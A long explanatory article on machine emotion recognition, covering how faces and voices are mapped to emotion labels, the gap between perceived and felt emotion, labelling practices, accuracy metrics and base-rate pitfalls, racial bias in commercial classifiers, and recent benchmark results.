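# Machine emotion recognition: how well it works, how it can be used and misused, and how it is regulated

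## What an emotion recognition system infers, and what counts as a right answer

Emotion recognition is the use of machines to infer a person's emotional state from signals such as the face, the voice, the body or written words. It belongs to affective computing, a field named after a 1997 book by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. ("Affect" is the general word for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure or arousal.) Call centres use it on customers, carmakers on drivers and analysts on social media posts, and developers build it into chatbots for education and health care. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) describes the technology as having moved out of the laboratory into nearly every part of daily life. European Union law defines it more narrowly, covering only inference from biometric data such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm.

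The output usually looks like a measurement, such as "angry, 87%" or a line on a chart that rises and falls during a call. Whether it is a measurement depends on what the system's makers count as the right answer, and they have several options.

### From signal to decision

In a call centre, for example, an emotion recognition system records the caller, cuts the recording into short frames and describes each frame by a set of numbers, called features. In older systems, engineers chose the features, such as pitch and loudness; current systems mostly use a longer list that a large neural network has learned to extract from speech. A model then maps the features to an output, which may be a single label ("anger"), a probability for each of several labels, or a position on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The model learned this mapping from examples that people had labelled. In response to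 the output, a supervisor may join the call, or the software may prompt the agent to apologise.

Other signals go through much the same steps. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the tasks for the latest round of an emotion recognition research competition. Three of the competition's four tracks use video clips with sound and speech, and the fourth uses brain activity, which the organisers recorded with electrodes and near-infrared light. Many recent entries combine the middle steps in one multimodal language model, which takes in a clip and describes the emotion without being limited to a fixed list of labels, but human judgements still determine whether the description is right.

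Each step can go wrong separately. A program may track the corners of a mouth perfectly but infer the wrong emotion, and a correct label can still lead to a bad decision.

### Felt, displayed and perceived emotion

Felt emotion is what the person experiences. Displayed emotion is what the face, voice and words show. Perceived emotion is what observers say the person seems to feel. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that psychologists have long conflated the three. Most studies of how accurately people recognise emotion used posed photographs. The person in the picture felt nothing in particular, so there was no emotion to recognise, and the studies could only measure whether viewers agreed about how a face looks.

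One of their examples is a worker who smiles to hide anger at the boss. In a filmed meeting, the boss might announce weekend shifts, and the worker might smile and say that it's no problem. Colleagues in the meeting would say that he took it well, and a system trained on labels from people like them would output "happy". That output is right when scored against the colleagues' judgment but wrong when scored against what the worker felt, and training on a million more clips labeled the same way would not correct that error.

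Annotators will seldom notice that a worker's smile is faked. People are much worse at telling a genuine expression from a deliberate one than at naming the emotion it shows, according to the research review *Expression Authenticity*. Psychologists call the norms behind the worker's smile "display rules", and jobs with a boss or customers have many of them.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between how speakers rate their own emotions and how others rate them. They trained models on podcast clips that outside listeners had rated for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated or calm). They then tested the models on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state just after talking. Agreement was scored from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). On arousal, their audio model scored 0.48 against outside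 raters and 0.03 against the speakers. On valence, a model that worked from the transcript scored 0.62 against the raters and 0.32 against the speakers. The human raters did no better, with ratings that agreed with the speakers' at about zero for arousal and 0.30 for valence. The models had learned to rate emotion as outside listeners do, including where those listeners' ratings differ from the speakers' own.

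Perceived emotion is sometimes the right target. A tool that coaches public speakers should predict what emotions an audience will hear in them, regardless of what the speakers feel. It is a problem when a vendor tests a product against observers' judgments but sells it as a detector of the stress or anger a person feels.

### Three accounts of what an emotion is

Whether an outward display can reveal a feeling at all depends on what emotions are, which psychologists have not settled. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues sort the competing theories by how much variation each predicts among expressions of the same emotion.

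According to basic emotion theory, a handful of emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have their own biological machinery and typical expression. Paul Ekman is the theory's best-known proponent, and Carroll Izard and Jessica Tracy have defended related versions. The classic evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where Ekman asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, for instance, their child had died. Americans recognised the resulting faces, and the New Guineans recognised posed American ones, as the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts. People often don't show the typical expression. Proponents attribute this to outside influences such as display rules, deliberate suppression and measurement error. The theory is encouraging for engineers because it implies that better sensors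 and more data should make these emotions easier to detect in any country.

In appraisal theory, developed by Klaus Scherer, Phoebe Ellsworth and others, an emotion arises from a person's evaluation of whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant, and whether it helps or hinders a goal. In Scherer's version, these checks happen one after another and drive the movements of the face. A machine might then be able to infer that a person found something unexpected or obstructive without being able to name the emotion, because different sequences of checks can all lead to what people call anger.

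The theory also suggests that a machine should do better when the speaker has something at stake. To test this, El-Tawil's group had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each passage mattered to the speaker. On the monologues, agreement between predicted and self-reported valence reached 0.8 in the top group and was about zero in the lowest groups. This fits the theory, but the model that reached 0.8 had also rated the passages, so the top group may consist partly of passages whose wording was easy for it.

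Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion predicts the most variation. She argues that the brain constructs each instance of anger or fear as it happens, from the state of the body, past experience and concepts learned along with a language and culture. Anger in a traffic jam and anger in a pay negotiation may have no physical signs in common that a sensor could detect. People scowl, smile, cry or go quiet depending on the situation and what they are trying to achieve. If she is right, there will be a limit to how accurate a system can be using only a face or voice, a system trained in one setting will do worse in another, and most improvement will come from knowing the context and the individual.

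The camps disagree less than this suggests. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in the basic-emotion tradition, as accepting that no set of muscle movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. The camps still dispute whether the variation is noise around a template for each emotion or is itself the norm.

Some newer evidence supports a position in between. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, researchers asked tens of thousands of people in six countries to mimic facial expressions and say what the expressions meant to them. Using a neural network, they identified 28 dimensions of expression with distinct meanings, and 63% of that meaning was shared across the countries. These results concern what people take an expression to mean, which can differ from what the person making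 it feels, since someone can smile while furious.

### Where the labels come from

Makers of a system first have to choose a format for labeling emotions. Categories are easy to understand and force a choice. One track of the MER competition allows six (neutral, anger, happiness, sadness, worry and surprise), which can't describe someone who is relieved and embarrassed at once. Scales of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is) allow gradations but blur distinctions that matter, since fear and anger can both be unpleasant and highly activated. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, used both categories and scales on customer service chats, and added a scale for dominance, roughly how much in control the customer feels. Their annotators agreed moderately on categories and valence, less on arousal, and least on dominance.

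Someone then has to supply the right answers, which engineers call the ground truth. The easiest source is the instruction given to an actor. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,902 Italian recordings by 431 speakers, who were assigned one of seven emotions to perform in each. Five listeners then judged each clip. A single listener named the assigned emotion 66.4% of the time, while the most common answer among the five matched it 79.1% of the time, because pooling votes cancels some individual errors.

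The best model in the study recovered the assigned emotion in 82.5% of test clips, averaged over the seven emotions, which was better than humans did on this task. But the model had learned from 4,142 clips made under the same instructions, and it was identifying the emotion people had been told to express, which they may not have felt. When Giordano and colleagues instead trained and scored models on the listeners' most popular answer, the best result was 74.6%.

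Labels for unscripted material usually come from hired annotators, whose judgements are easier to collect than self-reports and, like a model's, are based on outward behaviour. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives both reasons for the practice. Annotators also disagree with each other. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of facial expression videos, 1,242 people at a North American university picked the best label for each clip they saw. Their agreement was 0.305, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, even though they were a fairly uniform group with an average age of 20.

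Inoshita argues that some of this disagreement will never go away. Adding annotators gives a more precise estimate of how opinion splits over a clip, but if the clip is ambiguous, the split remains, even when a system outputs "sad, 95%". The organisers of MER 2026 drop annotators who differ too much from the majority in a trial run, then take a majority vote. This makes the labels more consistent but cannot bring them closer to what the people on screen felt.

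The remaining option is to ask the person. For the brain-activity track of the same competition, 30 volunteers watched film clips and moved a joystick to report their valence and arousal second by second. But people misjudge or misreport their states, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words. The timing of self-reports also matters. In a set of acted conversations, speakers rated themselves after watching the recording, and El-Tawil and colleagues found that these self-ratings agreed far better with outside ratings (0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence) than those in the monologues did. This may be partly because the conversations were acted and partly because people who watch themselves on video become observers too.

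No available measure of emotion is better than self-report. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Lian and colleagues describe brain signals as a more direct measure of the inner state, but they still score the readings against the joystick ratings. A machine can therefore be "superhuman" only in the sense that it predicts what someone will report feeling better than other people can. Showing that it identifies the feeling more accurately than the person does would require independent evidence of the feeling, which does not currently exist.

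### How to read a score

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, means little unless it is compared with the score a system could get by guessing or by always giving the same answer. With seven equally common emotions, random guessing gets about 14%. In real settings, some emotions are more common than others. Neutral messages dominate the chats that Labat and colleagues collected, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have fairly high accuracy without detecting any emotion. One way to make rare emotions count as much as common ones is to calculate recall for each emotion (the share of its true cases that the system finds) and average the results. The 82.5% above is an average of this kind.

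The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of the system's positive calls that are correct), so it is low if either is low. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Outside readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored an average F1 of 0.32 against the writers' labels. Readers from other groups scored 0.28, and language models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.40. The models did best, but their score was still low. The writers' labels don't quite measure felt emotion, because the form asked which emotions their posts expressed.

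For scales, the simplest measure is the average size of the error. The best baseline in the joystick task is off by 0.23 on valence and 0.20 on arousal, on scales from 0 to 1. If the true ratings were spread evenly, a program that always answered 0.5 would be off by 0.25. Researchers often prefer the concordance correlation, which is the measure behind El-Tawil's figures:

concordance = 2·r·s₁·s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

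Here r is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. Predictions that rise and fall with the labels but are consistently too high have a high ordinary correlation but a lower concordance.

### From the signal back to the emotion

Barrett and colleagues set out four criteria a signal must meet to count as evidence of an emotion. Reliability means that it regularly accompanies the emotion, so angry people would mostly scowl. Specificity means that it accompanies only that emotion, so people wouldn't also scowl when they are concentrating or have indigestion. Generalisability means that both hold across people, situations and cultures. Validity requires showing that the person really is in the state in question, which is difficult without an independent measure of emotion.

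One convention treats a reliability of 70% to 90% as strong and 20% to 39% as weak. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis that found the expected facial configuration in about 22% of emotional episodes, near the bottom of the weak range. A system can also fail to generalise from one person to another within the same scene. A MER baseline that combined sound, words and picture scored 82% on people who were speaking, but 55% when the organisers applied it to people who were listening.

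Suppose, though, that a detector is both reliable and fairly specific. It still does not follow that a person it flags is probably angry. Reliability is the probability of the signal given the emotion, and the user of the system needs the probability of the emotion given the signal. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(angry | flag) = P(flag | angry) × P(angry) ÷ P(flag)

The term P(angry) is the base rate, meaning how common anger is in the group before anyone takes a reading. Imagine a firm with 1,000 employees, of whom 50 are angry on a given day. Its detector catches 80% of the angry ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (The numbers are illustrative.)

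| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 of the 1,000 people, and only 40 of those flagged, about 30%, are angry. A manager who acts on a flag will be wrong more than twice as often as right. The vendor can still truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy, since 895 of the 1,000 readings are correct, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate because only 50 of the 1,000 people are angry.

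A more sensitive detector would barely help. If it caught all 50 angry employees and raised the same number of false alarms, 34% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4% for half of the flags to be right. The setting matters as much as the detector's design. On a complaints line where half the callers are angry, 89% of the original detector's flags would be right, so a figure from a trial there is a poor guide to how the same product will perform in an office.

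Daily monitoring makes the problem of false flags worse. If the errors fall at random, an employee who is never angry has about an 88% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in 20 working days. If the errors fall on the same 95 people each time, perhaps because their resting faces look like scowls, those people are falsely flagged every day.

All this assumes the 80% and 10% are rates for felt anger. If the vendor tested the system against annotators' labels, the 40 correct flags mark people who look angry to others, and the share of flagged people who feel angry could be even lower.

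The harm from a wrong reading depends on who receives it. Emotion recognition is dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Li and colleagues list therapeutic chatbots, content moderation and deception detection among its applications. The same software can report that someone is "distressed" to a counsellor who offers help, a lender who picks that moment to offer a loan, or a manager who is deciding whom to let go. If the reading is wrong, the counsellor has asked an unnecessary question, but the manager may have put a false entry in someone's personnel file.

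## Inferring emotion from faces

Charles Darwin argued in 1872 that people everywhere express emotions with the same facial movements. Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory grew out of that idea. *From seeing to showing*, a review of the field, suggests that the early dominance of Ekman's theory may be one reason psychologists have studied how people perceive expressions more than how they produce them. Engineers inherited this imbalance, since the labels on nearly all their labelled pictures of faces record what observers thought the faces expressed.

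### Describing a face without naming an emotion

In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a notation for facial movement. Coders break an expression into action units, each the visible effect of one muscle or a small group of muscles. In action unit 12, for example, the corners of the lips move up and out, and in action unit 4 the brows move down and together. Coders also grade each movement's intensity from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of studies that used FACS to test consumer products, lists nine action units in the upper face and 18 in the lower face, plus codes for the head and eyes.

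FACS has no codes for emotions. A coder who writes 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 is recording lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tense lids and tight lips. To label this combination as anger, the coder needs a second set of rules, such as EMFACS, from Ekman's group. Several versions of the rules are in use. This is a common one:

| Emotion | Predicted action units | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6 + 12 | Raised cheeks, lip corners pulled up |
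| Sadness | 1 + 4 + 15 | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners pulled down |
| Surprise | 1 + 2 + 5 + 26 | Raised brows, wide eyes, dropped jaw |
| Fear | 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 7 + 20 + 26 | As for surprise, but with brows drawn together, tense lids and stretched lips |
| Anger | 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 | Lowered brows, tense and staring eyes, tight lips |
| Disgust | 9 + 15 + 16 | Wrinkled nose, lip corners and lower lip pulled down |

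All four movements for surprise also belong to fear, so a coder who overlooks the brows and lips will confuse the two. Action unit 4 is part of sadness, fear and anger, and people also make it when they concentrate or face the sun. Some of the 55 studies in the consumer-product review inferred emotions from action units in ways that conflict with FACS.

### Two routes from a picture to an emotion

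Software can automate this process by copying the human coder. It finds the face in the image, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the face to a standard position. It then estimates which action units are active and how strongly, and applies rules like those in the table. For the worker in the earlier example, who smiles when the boss announces weekend shifts, the software might find a strong action unit 12 and hardly any action unit 6. A strict rule would not classify this as happiness, so here the system might do better than his colleagues. But many people can raise their cheeks at will, and a broad smile pushes them up anyway.

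The advantage of identifying facial movements first and then inferring emotion from them is that people can check the first step. A trained coder can confirm from the video that the brows were lowered, but not that lowered brows meant anger.

In the other approach, developers train a neural network directly on pictures with emotion labels, without first identifying muscle movements. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to raise the probability it gives to the correct label. Developers don't specify which features the network should use, so it may rely on brows, but it may equally rely on lighting, age, skin colour or the background if those happen to predict the labels.

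Such a network can only be as good as its labels, and their quality varies a lot. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main collections. RAF-DB has 15,339 images, with about 40 annotators for each. AffectNet has 318,969 images but only one or two annotators for each, so many of its labels are one person's opinion. DFEW has 12,059 video clips of faces, with ten annotators for each. The clips come from films, so the faces are those of actors.

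Since 2025 several groups have combined the two routes in multimodal language models that first write out the action units and then name an emotion. Wu and colleagues' survey includes TAG, which draws boxes around the parts of the face it cites, and ActFER, which can inspect regions of the face more closely before answering. The output is easier to follow than a label alone, but, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it may not reflect how the model arrived at the label. All these systems still depend on people's faces moving in consistent ways when they feel an emotion, and writing out the action units doesn't show whether they do.

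### How often the predicted face appears

The Association for Psychological Science commissioned the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues to settle what the evidence supports. The review's five authors started from different theories and examined more than 1,000 papers. They assessed whether adults, infants, people born blind and members of remote societies make the expected facial expressions in emotional situations, and separately whether viewers infer the expected emotions from those expressions.

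Researchers have found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the link is not reliable or specific enough to infer a particular person's emotion from facial movements alone.

The evidence that viewers agree about the emotion in a face depends partly on how researchers collected it. Viewers who pick from a short list of emotion words agree well with one another. When they must choose their own words, agreement drops, and it is lower still in some small-scale societies. Annotators of training data nearly always pick from a list, so some of the consistency in their labels comes from the format.

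*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that had recorded people's faces during one of the six basic emotions. The complete predicted expression appeared about 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions as well, such as a lowered brow without the tight lips, raised the figure to 23%. The average correlation between how intensely people said they felt an emotion and how intensely their faces showed it was 0.30. Squaring that gives 0.09, so differences in expression accounted for about 9% of the differences in reported feeling. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

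Defenders of basic emotion theory can fairly reply that laboratory emotions are often mild, and that someone alone in front of a screen has nobody to signal to. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues on evolutionary grounds that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on what our ancestors stood to gain or lose by showing it. Showing a child one's fear of a dangerous animal is useful, for example, while envy, regret and jealousy appear to have no distinctive facial expression. This may well rescue the claim that expressions evolved, but it doesn't help engineers, because a camera cannot detect an expression that a person had good reason not to make.

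People also don't consistently make the predicted faces when they are trying to communicate emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports a study in which actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion, and coders recorded their facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers also interpreted a face differently when they saw the scenario next to it.

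### What six million videos add

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from YouTube videos. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to find which expressions go with which situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions. The sample was about six million clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 facial expressions most commonly shared around the world*. Earlier studies had mostly relied on surveys. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) explains that researchers could not have gone through so much footage by hand.

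Each of the 16 expressions had its own pattern of associations with contexts, and the patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This much regularity in ordinary behaviour was striking because researchers had typically studied small samples of posed photographs.

The study measured whether an expression that is more common at weddings than elsewhere in one region is also more common at weddings in other regions. Such an expression could still be rare at weddings, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that 70% of wedding guests make the same face. A reader could get that impression from Anwar's account for the University of California, which says that people from different cultures "share about 70 percent of the facial expressions" they use in response to situations.

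Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a look of awe appears in 1% of all clips and 3% of fireworks clips in every region of the world. The association would be universal and easy to detect with millions of clips, but 97% of the fireworks clips would not contain the expression.

So the three bodies of work can all be right. Durán and Fernández-Dols estimated how often a person who feels an emotion makes one particular face. Barrett and colleagues asked whether such faces are good enough evidence to identify a person's emotion. Cowen and colleagues compared the average frequency of expressions across situations, and did not know what anyone in the videos felt. They also looked for a wider range of expressions than the six in the table above. Expressions can follow the same pattern around the world and still reveal little about what a particular person feels.

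The labels are disputed, though. The expression network learned from the judgements of English-speaking annotators in India, who chose among emotion words. In a commentary in *Nature*, Barrett argued that such a network reproduces people's inferences about faces, and that its output should not be mistaken for a record of emotional expression. That seems correct, but it would not explain why those inferences correlate with similar situations in so many countries.

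A later study by some of the same researchers measured felt emotion more directly. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked the viewers what they had felt. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings, and about more kinds of feeling than the six prototypes suggest. It is compatible with the low figures from the meta-analyses, because a slight movement can improve a prediction without being a full expression. Individuals also differed greatly. Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells tools for measuring expression, and several of his co-authors work there.

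### Commercial classifiers from 2018 to 2022

Companies were selling face-reading software well before psychologists had settled these questions. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (2020), Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues tested eight products on 937 video clips of the six basic emotions, some posed on request and others spontaneous. The products scored between 48% and 62%, compared with 17% for guessing, and human observers did better overall.

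The two best products came close to the human observers on the posed clips, but accuracy was lower on the spontaneous ones. A demonstration with someone pulling faces at a webcam would therefore have given a buyer too good an impression of the product.

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue tested two emotion recognition services for racial bias, using 400 portraits of professional basketball players. On average, Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, rated Black players about twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service rated them about three times as contemptuous. A gap remained when Rhue compared players with similar smiles, although Microsoft's disappeared as the smiles got wider.

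Rhue didn't need to know what any player felt. If two groups smile about equally for a team portrait, a large difference in their anger scores needs explaining. But the sample included only male athletes in one league, and the smile scores came from the same software as the emotion scores. The training labels are a likely source of such bias. If annotators see anger more readily in Black faces, a network trained to reproduce their labels will do the same, and it will score as accurate when tested against labels from similar annotators.

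In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face service. Its reasons included the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people. The 2018 and 2020 figures describe products of that time and cannot be carried over to current models.

### Current models against annotators' labels

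By late 2026 the main competitors were small models trained to recognize emotion and larger, general multimodal language models with no special training in it. In November, Wu, Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds in *UEmo-D1* (2026). Their own model, UEmo-D1, has three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It takes in a face and a list of emotions and outputs a probability for each emotion, without written reasoning.

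The face test used 500 examples from each of four datasets. The table compares UEmo-D1 with four proprietary models: Qwen3-VL-Plus, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the scores measure agreement with the datasets' labels, so they concern perceived emotion.

| Dataset | Material | UEmo-D1 | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAER-S | Stills from television shows | 51.6% | 28.8–31.9% |
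| DFEW | Film clips | 69.8% | 50.0–56.4% |
| FERPlus | Photographs, relabelled | 82.8% | 67.6–74.8% |
| FER2013 | Photographs | 63.0% | 55.4–61.6% |
| Average | | 66.8% | 51.5–56.0% |

The small model scored about 11 points higher than the best proprietary one, Qwen3-VL-Plus. Without CAER-S, the gap would be under 8 points. On FER2013 it is 1.4 points, too small to mean much with 500 photographs.

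UEmo-D1's lead depended on training with labelled faces. Its training data included about 200,000 of them, many from the same four datasets, though the researchers kept training and test examples apart. When they trained only on the other data (voices, scenes, conversations and social media posts), accuracy on faces fell from 66.8% to 30.2%, below the 34.5% of the model they had started from. This suggests that what the model learned about emotion from the other data did not transfer to faces.

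It may partly have learned how particular groups of annotators use particular words. Wu and colleagues make this point about the whole field in a survey that appeared in the same month and shares a lead author with UEmo-D1. On older datasets with fixed categories, proprietary models do worse than small specialised ones. On newer benchmarks designed for language models, proprietary models are competitive, and some specialised models do worse than open models with no emotion training. The survey pools results from many papers, on voices and scenes as well as faces, so differences in model size and training could explain some of the contrast.

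The two sets of photographs in the table show that scores depend heavily on the labels. FERPlus consists of FER2013 images relabeled using ten opinions per image. All five models score between 11 and 20 points higher on FERPlus, even though it has one more category to choose from. The 500 test images may not be the same ones, but differences in sampling are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Much of the apparent machine error on FER2013 is probably error in the labels. Human accuracy on FER2013 is also only about 65%, give or take five points, according to the researchers who released the dataset in 2013. UEmo-D1's 63% is therefore about as good as a person's score, though matching the labels means less when many of them are probably wrong.

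UEmo-D1's probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. On faces, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about four percentage points on average, compared with 11 or more for the other models the researchers could test this way. When it gives "sad" a probability of 80%, annotators will have labeled the face "sad" roughly 80% of the time. This is useful as long as users remember that the 80% is not the chance that the person is sad.

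Some of the specialised models were sensitive to the order of the answer options. When the researchers moved only the first option to the end of the list, the face accuracy of OneEmo, the runner-up, dropped from 56.2% to 50.1%. UEmo-D1, which had seen shuffled options in training, lost 0.3 points. The researchers also tested eight models with and without written reasoning, and seven labelled faces more accurately when they had to answer immediately. This suggests that reasoning in words from action units to emotions may make systems less accurate, though none of the eight models was built purely for that.

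How well the strongest general models would infer emotion from faces is unknown. The UEmo-D1 researchers used OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra to help process their data but did not test it on faces. They also did not break their results down by race, so the scores don't show whether the bias Rhue found has gone away.

### A test against what people said they felt

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, May 2026), a user study, tested emotion recognition against a harder standard, what participants said they had felt. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two unscripted conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot. A language model wrote the robot's lines and tried to steer each conversation towards a chosen emotion. During the conversations, a small neural network called SilNet, published in 2022, classified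 the participants' facial expressions, and a language model inferred their emotions from what was said. Afterwards, the participants reported what they had felt.

SilNet labelled 14 of the 40 conversations as disgust and 11 as anger, but the participants mostly reported happiness (14), calmness (9) or attention (8). Of the eight conversations in which participants reported attention, SilNet labelled five as disgust.

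The network had no category for calmness, attention or neutrality, so its score excludes conversations in which participants reported those states. In the remaining 21 conversations, its output matched the self-report five times (23.8%), while random guessing among six emotions would average three and a half matches (16.7%). A random guesser would get five or more right about a quarter of the time. Because 14 of the 21 participants reported happiness, a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 67%.

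The language model agreed with the self-report in 45% of cases. Its task was harder in one way, since its score covered all 40 conversations and many more emotions. But the robot's lines provided clues, because they were designed to evoke a particular emotion, which was happiness in half of the conversations. Always answering "happy" would have scored 35%. The model was right in 12 of the 14 conversations where people reported feeling happy, but in only three of the 17 where they reported feeling calm or attentive.

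Dragut and colleagues attribute the facial results to a "poker face" effect. They suggest that people concentrate when they talk to a machine, and that a concentrating face resembles an angry or disgusted one. This is plausible and fits Barrett and colleagues' finding that a scowl is not specific to anger. But the study had no comparison group talking to a human, so it is unclear whether the robot affected people's expressions or the network outputs "disgust" too readily. The participants were also in a laboratory, where they may have felt they were being tested. The study used one old network and 20 people, so it is weak evidence of how well the best current model would do.

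Dragut and colleagues nonetheless recommend that designers give a person's words more weight than their facial expression. They suggest that if a person keeps looking serious while saying cheerful things, the robot should ask how the person is finding the conversation.

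## Inferring emotion from voice and from several signals together

A recording of speech contains both words and tone of voice, which can suggest different emotions. A worker might tell his boss brightly that weekend shifts are no problem, or say the same words flatly after a long pause. The transcript would be the same, so a system needs the audio to tell them apart.

### From acoustic features to audio language models

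Emotion can affect a voice's pitch, loudness, tempo and quality. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and engineers measure its average and how much it varies. Voice quality is how breathy, rough or tense a voice sounds. Engineers usually measure it with jitter (small irregularities in pitch from one vibration to the next), shimmer (the same irregularities in loudness) and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which is low when a voice is hoarse.

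Older systems summarise these features over the whole utterance and pass the summary to a classifier. Engineers can see what such a system measures, but no feature is specific to one emotion. A speaker with a high voice may be excited or may be a child, and people also talk louder in a noisy room. A recording of how the person normally sounds helps, but a system usually has no such baseline when a stranger calls.

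Since about 2020, many systems have started from self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0. Developers train these models on large amounts of unlabelled speech by hiding parts of each recording and making the model predict what is missing. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of emotion-labelled clips. According to *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (2025), features learned this way outperform hand-built ones.

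Audio language models combine a speech model with a large language model, so a user can play a clip and ask in plain words what the speaker seems to feel. Developers usually build them by adapting a model that already handles text.

Progress may be slower than this sequence suggests. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained 43 audio models from different periods on the same two collections of unacted speech. They found that performance improved by smaller amounts over time and then plateaued after the arrival of transformers, the network design behind both wav2vec 2.0 and language models.

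### Why arousal is easier to hear than valence

Anger and delight can both make people speak louder, faster and at a higher pitch. Those cues indicate that a person is emotionally aroused, but not whether the feeling is pleasant. What the person says often makes that clear.

Human raters show the same pattern. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026), one group of people rated transcripts of 627 speech segments from the Canadian House of Commons, and another rated the videos. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.71 for sentiment (how positive or negative the speech was) but only 0.12 for arousal, so readers could tell almost nothing about how worked up the politician seemed to viewers.

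Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 model on about 84 hours of podcast speech. They then used software to transcribe the clips and read the transcripts aloud in an unemotional voice, which kept the words but removed the speakers' tone. With the synthetic voice, concordance between the model's predictions and the human ratings fell from 0.745 to 0.041 for arousal, but only from 0.634 to 0.386 for valence. The transcripts had about one error for every three words, so accurate ones might have led to a higher valence score.

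The model took only audio as input, but during fine-tuning it learned to make crude use of the spoken words. It gave neutral sentences lower valence scores when they contained a negation, probably because negations were slightly more common in the less pleasant training clips. A product that claims to infer valence from "tone of voice" may therefore rely partly on the words, and it could do worse in a language its developers didn't train it on.

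The advantage for arousal also applies only to emotion as listeners perceive it. In the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues used, the audio model's estimates of arousal matched listeners' ratings fairly well but hardly matched the speakers' own.

### From actors to parliament

Actors are convenient for researchers because they can perform any emotion on request. They usually express one emotion at a time, in a quiet room, and often all say the same sentence. In everyday speech, people hold back, feel several things at once and get interrupted. The most widely cited collection of emotional speech, IEMOCAP, is nevertheless acted. An older set of recordings of German children talking in a more natural setting is larger and more realistic, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out, but researchers have largely abandoned it.

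Licht tested how much the performance of multimodal language models depends on the material, using acted clips and the parliamentary videos. In the acted clips, 24 actors each spoke two sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in a neutral state and in seven emotions. The models received picture and sound and rated how strong the emotion was, and Licht compared their ratings with the average human rating.

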